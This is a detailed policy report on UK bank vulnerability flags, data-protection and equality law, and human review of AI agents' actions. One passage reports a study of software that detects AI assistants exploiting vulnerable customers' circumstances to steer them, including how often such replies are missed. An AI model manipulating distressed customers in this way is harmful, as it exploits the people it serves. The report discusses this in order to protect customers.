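*Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a large UK bank. When someone can no longer manage their money, a person they chose earlier can take over by registering a power of attorney with the bank, and the bank asks how much capacity the customer has lost. The researchers found 16,742 customers who had lost financial capacity by the time of registration. They compared them over the preceding ten years with 50,226 customers matched on age, gender, income and other traits.

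The two groups diverged gradually. Spending on household bills, insurance and charity was already higher in the first group ten years before registration. Travel fell about eight years before registration, and spending on self-care, such as clothes, fell about six years before. Financial errors, such as forgotten PINs, increased only in the last two years. In the final five years, the share of customers who bought clothes was 9.1 percentage points lower in the first group than in the comparison group. The share who received attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care, was 29.8 percentage points higher.

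A difference between groups can be real but too small to be much use in judging one person. In those five years, the customers who later lost capacity asked for about 0.002 more PIN resets a month than the others. The sample was large enough for the researchers to be confident that this was not chance, but it amounts to one extra reset per customer every 500 months, or about 42 years. A bank that flagged people for forgetting a PIN would mostly flag people who were not losing capacity.

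Even a strong signal produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. For example, a signal might appear in 40% of customers who are losing capacity and 10% of everyone else, about the same gap as for attendance allowance. The study had one affected customer for every three unaffected ones, but among a bank's older customers the affected share might be 2%.

| | Same mix as in the study | Older customers at a bank |
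|---|---|---|
| Customers | 400 | 10,000 |
| Losing capacity | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 80 |
| False alerts | 30 | 980 |
| Precision | 57% | 8% |

The signal is equally good in both columns, with recall of 40% in each. Precision falls sharply because there are many more unaffected customers who can be flagged by mistake. A supplier that tests its tool on a balanced sample can therefore honestly report a level of precision that no bank will see in practice.

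Trendl and colleagues were not trying to build a tool that flags individuals, and they published no error rate for one. They had no medical diagnoses, and some customers in the comparison group may have had undetected dementia, since most people have no power of attorney. The data did not show what people bought with cash, and many older customers prefer to use cash.

American data support this. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) linked 20 years of credit records to medical claims for more than 80,000 older people living in single households. Missed payments and poor credit ratings were more common up to six years before a dementia diagnosis. Several other illnesses checked for comparison showed no similar pattern, so ill health alone doesn't explain the result. This doesn't mean that a missed payment is likely to be a sign of dementia,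 because people miss payments for many reasons that are more common than dementia.

*The WALLET Study*, a small American feasibility study of people with early memory loss, suggests how a bank might use such signals better. The researchers checked each person's current account statements for unusual patterns, then interviewed the person about them. Using both steps, they could establish with high certainty whether someone had lost wealth or been financially exploited. They also warn against assuming that everyone with memory loss lacks financial capacity. A bank could ask the customer about an unusual pattern and set a flag only after hearing the answer.

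### Scores built from transactions and conversations

In a joint statement, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describe a firm that analysed transactions and chat to give each customer a potential vulnerability "score", which it used to adjust the support it offered (FCA and ICO, 2026). The example first appeared in the FCA's *Consumer support outcome* (2025). The regulators present it as a way to identify and support customers, but their joint statement has no figures on how often the score was right.

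A simple vulnerability score might add 30 points when a customer writes that she has lost her job and another 30 when her wages stop arriving. Using both signals helps because either can be misleading on its own. She may have had her wages paid into another bank, and "I've lost my job" may be a joke or refer to a job she lost three years ago. If both signals appear in the same month, she has probably lost her job.

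The bank then has to choose the score at which a customer gets a flag, and that choice trades precision against recall. With made-up numbers for the illustrative bank:

| Flag everyone who scores at least | Customers flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 85% | 3% |
| 50 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 75% | 12% |
| 20 | 300,000 | 180,000 | 60% | 36% |

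All three rows describe the same score. A supplier's claim that its tool is "85% accurate" means little unless the supplier also states the cut-off and the recall.

Firms are increasingly trying AI to help identify vulnerable customers. Some firms in the FCA's July 2026 review of how firms monitor customer outcomes used it this way, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). Published error rates for detecting vulnerability are hard to find, but some exist for a related task. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested software that reads chats between customers and AI assistants and looks for replies that exploit a customer's vulnerability to steer them. It compared messages from vulnerable customers with matched messages from others.

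| Chats with | Exploitative replies missed, vulnerable customers | Exploitative replies missed, matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models | 15.0% to 28.6% | 8.1% to 15.8% |
| Closed-source models | 13.7% to 30.4% | 3.3% to 9.5% |

The software detects manipulation by the assistant, so these are not error rates for vulnerability flags. But they show that software that reads conversations can be least reliable for the customers it is meant to protect. The paper suggests this is because kind and manipulative replies to someone in distress both mention the person's situation, and so share most of their words. The software did worst with customers who knew little about the subject, perhaps because their messages contain fewer obvious signs of vulnerability than those of someone in distress.

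A good test of a conversation tool requires knowing each customer's actual circumstances, which a transcript alone doesn't reveal. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an AI agent that sorts UK fraud, scam and dispute cases, partly addresses this by linking phone transcripts to the bank's case records, so a tester can compare the agent's choice with the bank's classification. It also uses software-simulated customers to produce many more conversations. These are useful for checking that the agent handles a long exchange, but a simulated customer with dementia behaves as its designers think such a person would, so a bank that tested its flags only on simulated customers would partly be testing its own assumptions.

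Chat analysis also can't assess customers who don't use chat, including most of those who need paper statements.

### Registers that firms share

Fewer customers would have to repeat themselves if they could tell one organisation about a need and have every bank learn of it. The FCA and ICO give the example of a "tell us once" service, developed by a trade association, which lets people report a death to several banks and building societies at the same time.

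Information about a death is close to ideal for firms to share, because a death can be proved and doesn't change, whereas most characteristics of vulnerability are hard to prove and can change. If a customer recovers from depression and tells one bank, the others may keep the old entry for years. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so one clerk's typing error can become a flag at six firms, none of which knows where it came from. The regulators suggest that firms periodically check a sample of shared records.

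Even a correct entry may be about someone other than the vulnerable customer. When a man's death is reported, the bank knows to deal with his accounts. His widow, also a customer, may now struggle with the household bills, but her record won't show this unless the bank connects his death to her.

### Faults that build up in the records

A flag that was right when staff set it can still mislead an agent later, and some defects occur whatever the source.

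Vulnerability flags can go out of date. If a bank sets 10,000 flags a year for circumstances that last about 12 months and never removes any, after four years it has 40,000 flags, of which only 10,000 are current. Precision has fallen to 25%, even though every flag was correct when it was set. Deleting all flags after a year would fix this but would also erase records of permanent conditions such as blindness. Setting review dates by circumstance works better, perhaps six months after a job loss and several years, or never, for a permanent condition. The FCA and ICO cite a small wealth management firm that periodically reviews each client's circumstances, which is easier with a few hundred clients than with a million.

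A yes-or-no flag doesn't show an agent whether a customer needs help with their overdraft or their statements. It is least useful for people with several problems, and 37% of vulnerable adults have characteristics under more than one of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability. Firms may use such flags partly because they concentrate on finding vulnerable customers. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reported that when the FCA asked firms how they had adapted their products to these customers' needs, many instead described how they identified the customers.

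Recording specific needs helped one lender discover that it was automatically declining many credit applicants with mobility needs. It found this by comparing rejected applications with the support needs that applicants had reported. A rule was rejecting those whose main income was benefits, and the lender then reviewed it. A general "vulnerable" code would probably have hidden the pattern, because the other vulnerable applicants would have diluted it.

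Teams within a bank may record the same customer's vulnerability under different categories. A widow might appear as "bereavement" in the branch's records, "life event" in the call centre's and "financial difficulty" in the collections team's. An AI agent that looks for "bereavement" will find her in only one of the three. The bank can measure the problem by having two trained people independently sort the same 200 notes. If they agree on only 140, the category depends on who did the sorting for at least 60 customers. Some firms in the FCA's July review had checked their categories and improved how they recorded customer details.

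Banks flag vulnerable customers through contact with them, so customers who avoid contact are rarely flagged. These include people who never go online, people who hide debts or an addiction, and victims of abuse whose partner reads their post. If a bank has no flags in one of these groups, it has reason to look harder for vulnerable customers there.

**Proxies for age or poverty.** A scoring system can appear to detect vulnerability while mostly detecting low income. In the Financial Lives survey, 76% of unemployed adults and 73% of adults in households with an income below £15,000 had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. A bank that flagged every unemployed customer, knowing nothing else about them, could therefore expect a precision of about 76%, slightly better than the illustrative bank's 75%. Such a flag might be useful before an overdraft cut, but it would do little to identify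 customers who can't read a standard letter.

Age is an even weaker guide to vulnerability in general. Only 44% of people aged 75 or over had a characteristic of vulnerability, compared with 49% of all adults and 53% of those aged 18 to 24. Flagging everyone aged 75 or over would therefore be a less accurate way to find vulnerable customers than choosing at random. It would be much better at finding customers with particular needs, because this group is twice as likely as average to be in poor health and made up half of all digitally excluded adults in 2022.

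### How to estimate precision and recall from a sample

No bank has a list of which customers are really vulnerable, so it can't use its own records to calculate how accurate its vulnerability flags are. It can estimate this by asking a random sample of customers. Under data protection law, firms are also expected to take reasonable steps to keep such information accurate.

A sample used to measure recall, the share of vulnerable customers a firm flags, has to include customers without flags. The FCA and ICO mention a firm that checks at least 20 cases a month involving customers who had described themselves as vulnerable or whom staff had identified as vulnerable. This is a reasonable way to check how the firm treats those customers, but it can't measure recall, however many cases the firm checks, because the sample excludes the vulnerable customers it missed.

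The illustrative bank could draw random samples of 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged customers. An interviewer would ask each person about specific circumstances and needs, without knowing which sample the person came from. "Could you keep track of your account if paper statements stopped?" is a better question than "Are you vulnerable?", because people who reject the label can still answer it.

Suppose the results match the bank's true figures as closely as whole numbers allow.

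| | 400 flagged customers | 1,000 unflagged customers |
|---|---|---|
| Have any characteristic | 300 (75%) | 478 (47.8%) |
| Need paper statements | 75 (18.75%) | 38 (3.8%) |

Precision comes straight from the flagged sample, at 75% for any characteristic and about 19% for the paper-statement need. For recall, the bank first scales each sample up to the group it represents:

flagged customers who need paper = 18.75% × 80,000 = 15,000

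unflagged customers who need paper = 3.8% × 920,000 = about 35,000

recall = 15,000 ÷ (15,000 + 35,000) = 30%

The scaling matters because the bank interviewed one flagged customer in 200 but one unflagged customer in 920. Without scaling, the bank would divide 75 by the 113 people across the two samples who need paper, and conclude that its recall was 66%.

With samples this small, precision for any characteristic is known only to within about four percentage points. Recall for the paper-statement need is less certain because it depends on 38 people with that need in the unflagged sample. The 95% confidence interval for their share is 2.6% to 5.0%, so recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 38%, even before allowing for error in the flagged sample. Interviewing 4,000 unflagged customers would narrow that range to about 27% to 34%, but rarer needs would require even larger samples.

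Nonresponse can distort the survey's results more than sampling error does. The bank knows how to reach many flagged customers, for example by writing in large print, but it lacks that information for the rest. If unflagged customers who need paper statements are half as likely to respond as other unflagged customers, they will make up 1.9% of the replies instead of 3.8%. The bank would then estimate its recall at 46%, which is much too high. An online questionnaire would make this bias worse. Digitally excluded adults are hard to count even for the FCA, whose survey estimate fell from 7% in 2022 to 2% in 2024, partly because more people were using the internet and partly because the FCA could no longer adjust its results for internet use. Letters, phone calls and some home visits cost more, but they reach people an app can't.

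Interviews will still miss people who don't know that anything is wrong, such as a customer in the early stages of dementia. For them the bank can work backwards, as Trendl and colleagues did. It can take the last 500 customers who had a power of attorney registered because they had lost financial capacity, and count how many had a relevant flag a year earlier. If 60 did, recall a year ahead was 12% for that group. The check needs no interviews, and the bank can repeat it every year. It leaves out people who never arranged a power of attorney, who may well have the least help.

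## What privacy and discrimination law allow a bank to do with the flags

UK data protection law allows a bank to record that a customer is vulnerable and to let an AI agent use the record. It sets stricter conditions if the record concerns the customer's health, and stricter still if the agent makes an important decision without a person's involvement. The Equality Act sometimes requires a bank to treat a disabled customer differently and sometimes forbids it. In the US, the closest equivalent limits apply to lending.

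In their March 2026 joint statement, the FCA and ICO take the position that data protection law does not stop firms from supporting vulnerable customers. A bank therefore can't use privacy as an excuse for keeping no records. The Information Commission has since replaced the ICO, taking over its role and powers on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

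### A lawful basis for the flag

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), a bank needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Consent looks like the natural choice for a vulnerability flag, but customers can withdraw it at any time. According to the ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), asking for consent is misleading if the firm would use the data anyway. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.)

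A bank may do better to rely on legal obligation as its lawful basis, since FCA rules require it to take account of customers' needs. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition* suggests that this basis may suit regulated firms with duties to treat at-risk customers fairly. The bank could also rely on "legitimate interests" if it can show that it needs the data for a proper purpose and that the customer's rights do not outweigh that purpose.

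A newer basis, "recognised legitimate interest", requires no such weighing and covers safeguarding a "vulnerable individual", but that phrase has a much narrower meaning here than in the FCA's guidance. An adult qualifies only if the bank has reasonable cause to suspect three things: that they need care and support, that they face neglect or physical, mental or emotional harm, and that their needs leave them unable to protect themselves. A woman with advanced dementia whose nephew bullies her for money could qualify, but losing a job would not be enough.

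### The extra condition for health data

Health data is special category data, to which the law gives extra protection. A note that a customer has depression or failing sight is health data, whereas a note about redundancy or low savings is not. For health data, a bank needs a lawful basis and a second condition, such as the customer's explicit consent or "substantial public interest". To use the latter, it must also meet one of 23 more specific conditions in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The FCA and ICO name two that may help:

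- Paragraph 18 covers protecting children and at-risk adults from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm, and protecting their well-being.
- Paragraph 19 covers protecting the economic well-being of adults who are less able to protect it themselves because of injury, illness or disability.

Paragraph 19 is closer to a bank's work, but it applies only when the customer cannot consent, the bank cannot reasonably obtain consent, or asking for it would undermine the protection. If a customer rings to say that she overspends when her bipolar disorder is bad, the bank can ask for her explicit consent during the call, so it would struggle to justify using paragraph 19. Paragraph 19 fits well if a carer rings about a customer who no longer understands what a bank account is. A bank that relies on one of these conditions generally needs a written policy document covering its use of the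 data.

A guess about someone's health can also be special category data. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) applies the stricter rules if a firm intends to infer something about a person's health, or treats them differently because of such an inference, however unsure the firm is. A bank therefore needs the same legal grounds to use a dementia alert that is wrong nine times out of ten as it needs to use a doctor's letter.

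### Accuracy, data minimisation and impact assessments

The bank must take all reasonable steps to ensure that what it records is up to date and not misleading about any fact. A note that a customer "seemed confused on the phone" can be accurate even if the customer was well, but the same call can't support a note that the customer "has dementia". The bank should label an inferred flag as inferred and record its date and source, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the customer said.

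Data minimisation means holding enough personal data for the purpose and no more. A yes-or-no flag often holds too little, while three paragraphs of medical history hold far more than the bank needs to make a decision about statements. The bank must also delete the information once it no longer needs it.

The law also restricts using a flag for a new purpose. If a customer mentions depression so that the bank will write to her instead of phoning, the lending agent can't simply use that note to cut her overdraft. The bank would need a lawful basis for the new use and would have to show that it was compatible with the original one.

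A bank must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high risk. The assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people and how the bank will reduce them. The joint statement's examples of high-risk processing include using special category data on a large scale, using it to decide who can access a service, and making significant decisions through extensive profiling or automation. The illustrative bank almost certainly needs an assessment because it has 80,000 flagged customers and its agents can block accounts. The assessment should also cover the effects of mistaken flags.

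### Articles 22A to 22D on automated decisions

Four articles of the UK GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) govern important decisions that software makes alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) introduced them, and they have been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

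- Article 22A defines the decisions covered. They must have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone, with no meaningful human involvement.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use special category data, and bans them when they rely on recognised legitimate interest.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.
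- Article 22D lets the government adjust the definitions and add to the safeguards through regulations.

The ICO's latest guidance on these articles is a draft from March 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the draft will feed into a statutory code of practice. The contents list of Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still included an article on what to expect from the AI code. A bank should therefore treat the details as likely to change.

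**Significant effects.** The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. The draft does not directly cover the illustrative bank's other actions, but its tests suggest some likely answers about whether those are significant.

| Action | Likely to be a significant decision? |
|---|---|
| Refund a £25 fee | Rarely |
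| Move £12,000 between own accounts | No, if the agent only carries out the customer's instruction |
| Cancel a home insurance direct debit | Possibly, if the agent made the choice, because the customer may lose cover |
| Switch statements to digital | Not for most customers, but perhaps for those who can't go online |
| Cut an overdraft limit by £300 | Probably, for customers who depend on it |
| Block an account on suspicion of fraud | Often |

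If a decision would seriously affect only some customers, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the firm can accurately separate those customers from the rest. The illustrative bank can't do that for the switch to digital statements, because most of its customers who need paper statements have no flag.

Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer considers the relevant data, understands the system's limits and has the authority to change the result. The review must happen for every decision before it takes effect, and the ICO specifically rules out occasional spot checks. So an agent's significant decision falls outside these articles only in the highest approval tier, where a person approves it in advance. If staff only check a sample the next day, the decisions are still solely automated in law, though the check may be a sensible control.

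An instant fraud block is also solely automated, even if someone reviews it within the hour. If the reviewer keeps the block, that second decision involves a human, but the customer must still be able to ask for a review of the first. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a firm has up to a month to respond to the request, plus up to two more months in complex cases. That is too long for someone who can't buy food, so the Consumer Duty will usually require a faster answer.

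**Stricter conditions for special category data.** An agent can use health data to make a significant decision on its own only if the decision rests entirely on data the customer has explicitly agreed to let it use, is necessary for a contract with the customer, or is required or authorised by law. Article 22B also requires a substantial public interest for both the contract and legal routes, although the joint statement mentions this only for the legal route.

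A bank can use the contract route only if it has no reasonable, less intrusive alternative. It could hardly argue that an agent needs to know about a customer's cancer to decide on a £300 overdraft cut if "income reduced until June" would work just as well.

### Is sending someone to a slower queue a decision?

If the bank holds every request from a flagged customer until a member of staff can look at it, a person decides the request, so that decision is not solely automated. But software alone decides that this customer must wait when others do not, so Articles 22A to 22D may apply to the wait.

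There is a good case that the rules on automated decisions don't cover sending a flagged customer's request to a person. Under the ICO's draft, a system that automatically applies a simple rule chosen by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision. "If the record has a flag, send the request to the support team" looks like much the same kind of rule. A short wait also seems minor next to losing a benefit or being refused credit, and the customer gets the human attention that the safeguards are meant to provide.

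The opposing argument is that if software produced the flag by analysing a customer's spending and messages, the system had already evaluated her before the simple rule applied. The ICO's definition of a decision is broad enough to include the result of such an analysis if it influences what happens next. The ICO also warns that an effect that is small for most people can be significant for those at risk. A customer who needs to move £30 to her prepaid electricity account on a Friday night may have no power all weekend if the approval queue doesn't reopen until Monday.

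Both the source of the flag and the length of the wait therefore matter. If staff recorded a need that the customer described, and someone answers within the hour, Articles 22A to 22D probably do not apply to the queue. If her request goes into a two-day queue because of an inferred health score, they probably do apply, and the bank would also need to meet the stricter conditions for health data. The cases in between are unclear, and the draft has no example of a queue.

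A cautious bank can avoid most of the problem by telling customers why a request is being held, keeping the wait short and letting them ask not to have their requests held. The last step matters because a right to human intervention is little help to a customer who objects to waiting for a person's approval.

### When the Equality Act requires different treatment

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, protects disabled people among others. A person is disabled if a physical or mental impairment makes everyday activities substantially harder for them and this effect is long-term. "Long-term" generally means at least 12 months, though a person with cancer counts as disabled from diagnosis. Many customers with a health flag will qualify as disabled, but a customer whose only characteristic of vulnerability is a bereavement or low savings will not.

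A bank must make reasonable adjustments if its usual practice puts disabled customers at a substantial disadvantage, and it can't charge them for the adjustment. If a blind customer can't use the standard statements, the bank may have to supply them in braille or audio. If the only way to lift an account block is by phone, it may have to offer deaf customers a text service. The duty is anticipatory, so the bank has to plan for disabled customers in general rather than wait for one to ask. It can't meet the duty through flags alone, because customers without a flag may also be disabled.

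Different treatment becomes a problem when it disadvantages the customer. Treating someone less favourably because of a disability is direct discrimination, which a bank can't justify even if it meant well. Treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, such as erratic spending during an illness, is also discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A bank has a defence to this second claim if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known, but that would be hard to argue if one department had a note of it and failed to pass it on.

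A customer with bipolar disorder might ask the bank to delay any payment over £500 for a day, because she regrets what she buys during manic episodes. The delay is support she has asked for, and may be a reasonable adjustment. If the bank imposes the same delay on every customer with bipolar disorder, many of them get a worse service because of their diagnosis, which could well be direct discrimination.

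Now suppose a customer with dementia tries to send £12,000 to a new payee and can't explain why. Holding that payment while someone calls him is much easier to justify, because the bank is responding to signs of fraud in a particular transaction. The bank would struggle to defend an indefinite hold on all his payments as proportionate.

A rule that never mentions disability can also discriminate indirectly if it puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage and the bank can't justify the rule. The lender that automatically declined applicants living mainly on benefits risked this because it turned away many applicants with mobility needs.

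The Act makes a broad exception for age, which lets financial firms treat customers of different ages differently. But a firm that uses age to assess risk must use relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

### What US lenders can do with age and public assistance

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on several grounds, including age, marital status and income from public assistance. Its detailed rules, in Regulation B, apply to credit, so they could affect a cut to an overdraft line but not a switch to digital statements. Disability is not one of those grounds, but other laws, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, protect disabled customers.

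A lender can check that an applicant is old enough to sign a contract. Beyond that, what it may do with age depends on how it decides:

- A statistically sound credit scoring system can use age as a factor, but it can't count against an applicant aged 62 or over.
- In a judgement-based decision, the lender can consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether income will last for the term of the loan.
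- A lender can always consider the age of someone aged 62 or over in order to favour them.

A lender can't reject or mark down income just because it comes from public assistance. It can consider how long the payments are likely to continue, as it might with a temporary job.

A lender can't change the terms of an existing credit line because a customer has reached a certain age, retired or been widowed, unless there is evidence that the customer can't or won't repay. A US bank whose agent cut a widow's overdraft line because her record read "bereavement" would risk breaking this rule, even if the bank meant to protect her from debt. If her late husband's income had supported the line, the bank might be able to ask her to reapply.

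A major change to Regulation B in 2026 left these restrictions on the direct use of age and public assistance in place. The regulation had long included an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without good business reason. In April the CFPB published a rule that removed the test with effect from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that by then the agency had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

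The change matters for AI agents because they may never explicitly use a customer's age or benefits. Suppose an agent cuts credit lines for customers with irregular deposits, and most of them turn out to live on public assistance. The bank might have had to justify the policy under the old rule, but a claim under the new rule would probably need evidence that the bank intended to disadvantage those customers.

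Opponents argue that the CFPB has misread the law. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the wording on the effects test to 1977 and maintains that Congress, courts and regulators consistently supported it. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second such case. A bank that stopped testing its agents for unequal effects would be relying on the changes surviving these suits, and it could still face claims under state law.

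### What the agent needs to see

An AI agent should see information about a customer's vulnerability only if it changes how the agent should handle the action at hand, and only in the least revealing form that works. That is usually a support need or an instruction to send a particular kind of action to a person, and rarely a diagnosis.

| What the agent sees | Example | Advantage | Main drawback |
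|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Early dementia" | Might help with a situation nobody planned for | The agent has to guess what the customer needs, and may mention the illness or use it elsewhere |
| Support need | "Keep paper statements" | The agent can act on it at once | Someone has to record the need and keep it up to date |
| Routing instruction | "Ask the support team before paying anyone new" | Reveals little and leaves the judgement to a trained person | The customer has to wait |

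Suppose a customer's record contains an instruction to keep paper statements, a routing instruction for payments to new payees, and a diagnosis of dementia. The bank can keep all three in a separate system that the agent has to query before it acts. When the agent proposes digital statements, the system returns only "keep paper statements". When the agent prepares a payment to a new payee, the system returns the routing instruction. When the agent refunds a £25 fee, the system returns nothing, because the customer's dementia makes no difference to whether the bank owes her the money. Only a trained reviewer with a reason to see the diagnosis can open it.

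This arrangement also reduces risks that concern the regulator, according to WiredGov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI*. Agents may process more personal information than a task requires, and they may accidentally use or infer sensitive information. For example, an agent that only changes statement formats doesn't need a customer's full transaction history. If it could read that history, it might infer from pharmacy and hospital car park payments that the customer is ill, even if the bank has hidden the diagnosis.

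Sometimes the agent will learn about an illness anyway because the customer mentions it in a chat. It can respond to what she said, but it should not copy the whole message into her permanent record. It could ask, "Would you like us to write instead of phoning from now on?" and, if she agrees, save only that preference.

A bank that hides a customer's diagnosis from the agent must still follow the rules on health data. If the bank derived the instruction "ask the support team before paying anyone new" from a dementia diagnosis, it used health data to decide how to treat the customer. It also remains responsible for what the agent does with that instruction. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the regulator stressed this responsibility in October. The bank should therefore log which instruction the agent received and who set it,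 so it can explain the decision if the customer asks.

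## Whether a vulnerability flag should send an action to human review

A vulnerability flag alone is a poor reason to send an AI agent's action to a person for review. Most customers who could be harmed have no flag, and many of the actions an agent takes for flagged customers could not harm them. The evidence favours building safeguards into risky actions for every customer, then adding human review where a customer's recorded need makes an action dangerous for them.

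A bank has four main policies to choose from, and it can combine them:

- Review every action the agent takes for a flagged customer.
- Ignore individual flags and make each action safe for everyone.
- Review an action only when it could hurt someone with a need on the customer's record.
- Hand over to a person when the live conversation shows signs of trouble.

Each has supporters, though few of them were writing about approval tiers, so some only come close to the policy.

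### What customers want from a person, and what they get

Vulnerable customers are more likely than others to want and need help from a person. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,000 UK adults that the polling company Opinium conducted for the trade body. Vulnerable customers' most common request for improvement was easier access to a real person, chosen by 39% of them and 28% of other adults.

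In the same survey, 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool did not work for them, compared with 5% of other adults. The rate was 10% for people with one of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability and 42% for people with all four. Only 3% of the sample had low financial or digital capability. An online survey probably misses many people who struggle most with digital services, so the true failure rates may be higher.

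A survey of financially vulnerable customers by ArvatoConnect, which runs customer service for other companies and sells them AI, found worse problems. *Vulnerable People Trapped in 'AI Doom loops'*, published in June 2026, reports that 32% felt trapped in an "AI doom loop", in which automated systems kept redirecting them without solving the problem. When they contacted a provider for help, 23% reached a person easily, 35% did so only after significant effort and 15% could not reach one at all. The other 27% had not recently been in touch, so about one in five of those who had tried never reached a person.

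ArvatoConnect has a commercial interest in these results, because firms that worry about doom loops are its potential clients. The published results also omit the customer sample size. The company separately surveyed 1,000 senior decision-makers at financial firms, and only 29% of their organisations build in escalation to human support. That figure is perhaps more believable, since managers have little reason to make their firms look careless.

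Many people don't want a person involved in everything. In Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts, 31% of AI users saw a benefit in not having to discuss financial difficulties with anyone. However, 59% of respondents were highly concerned that AI would stop them discussing their financial needs with a real person.

People also dislike waiting. Retail Banker International's *Are customer expectations moving faster than banks*, an industry comment piece, cites research in which 68% of people at first preferred human support. They became six times more likely to choose AI when they would otherwise have to wait, and more than half said they would leave a queue within 15 minutes.

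These surveys support giving customers a quick way to reach a person. They are weaker support for having staff approve an agent's actions behind the scenes, because that doesn't give the customer anyone to talk to.

### Reviewing every action for flagged customers

The best argument for reviewing everything is that a bank can't predict every way an action could hurt someone. Suppose a customer with a gambling addiction has arranged for his rent to leave his account an hour after his wages arrive. His landlord changes banks, and the agent delays the payment by three days while it updates the details. Few lists of risky actions would include that delay, but it leaves £700 in his account over a weekend, and a reviewer who read the bank's notes on him might stop it.

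The policy is also easy to explain and audit, and it would guarantee attention to people with several characteristics of vulnerability, if the bank had flagged them.

PK Senyo, a professor of financial technology at the University of Southampton, would require financial firms to run a hybrid service with human support for vulnerable consumers. Those consumers would have access to people, but a person would not necessarily check every action.

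To estimate the workload, suppose a review takes six minutes, a reviewer works 35 hours a week, and flagged customers account for the same share of the illustrative bank's 200,000 weekly actions as they do of its customers.

| What staff review | Reviews a week | Hours a week | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action for the half of customers with a characteristic of vulnerability | 100,000 | 10,000 | 286 |
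| Every action for the 8% of customers with a flag | 16,000 | 1,600 | 46 |
| For customers with a flag, only the tenth of actions that could hurt someone | 1,600 | 160 | 5 |

Half of the bank's customers have a characteristic of vulnerability, but the bank doesn't know who most of them are. To be sure of reviewing every action for these customers, it would have to review all 200,000 actions, which would take about 570 people.

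Relying on flags would cut the team to 46 reviewers, costing about £1.6 million a year if each is paid £35,000. But the team would miss 440,000 of the 500,000 customers with a characteristic of vulnerability, and a quarter of the reviews would concern customers who have none.

Most of the work would also do little to prevent harm. At the agent's error rate of one in 500, those 16,000 actions include 32 mistakes, only about three of them in actions that could hurt someone. The team would spend 500 hours for each harmful mistake it had a chance to catch. If it reviewed only the tenth of actions that could hurt someone, it would see the same three mistakes and spend 50 hours on each.

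All 16,000 requests would have to wait for a reviewer. A team that works from nine to six on weekdays covers 45 of the week's 168 hours, so a flagged customer who asked for a £25 refund on Saturday morning would get it on Monday at the earliest. An unflagged customer would get the same refund immediately. Weekend and night shifts would shorten the wait but add to the cost.

Sending an action to human review because of a vulnerability flag can reduce a customer's independence. A blind customer who has run her own finances for thirty years, for example, would need a stranger's approval to move her savings. If her disability were the only reason for the check, the bank might also be discriminating against her. One person in the Payments Association survey reported that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney. Among vulnerable customers whose task had failed, 20%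 felt that the tool had made a negative assumption about them.

**Stigma.** Customers who expect extra checks have a reason to hide their circumstances. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* warns that people in financial distress may prefer anonymous AI tools to a human adviser. The paper is a response from an industry body whose contributors included major retail banks.

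The FCA's *Products and services* (2026) describes a firm that let customers rearrange their loan repayments themselves, then saw an unexpected rise in the number who identified themselves as vulnerable. The FCA does not explain the rise, but some people may find it easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger. If every disclosure meant waiting for human review, the bank's flags would probably miss even more of the people who need help.

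### Making every action safe for everyone

A bank can avoid relying on flags by changing how the agent carries out an action for every customer. When cancelling an insurance payment, the agent could name the policy, explain that the cover may end, and wait until the day before the next payment to cancel it. The bank then wouldn't have to work out which customers might misunderstand the cancellation. The agent could also give every customer 30 days' notice before cutting their overdraft.

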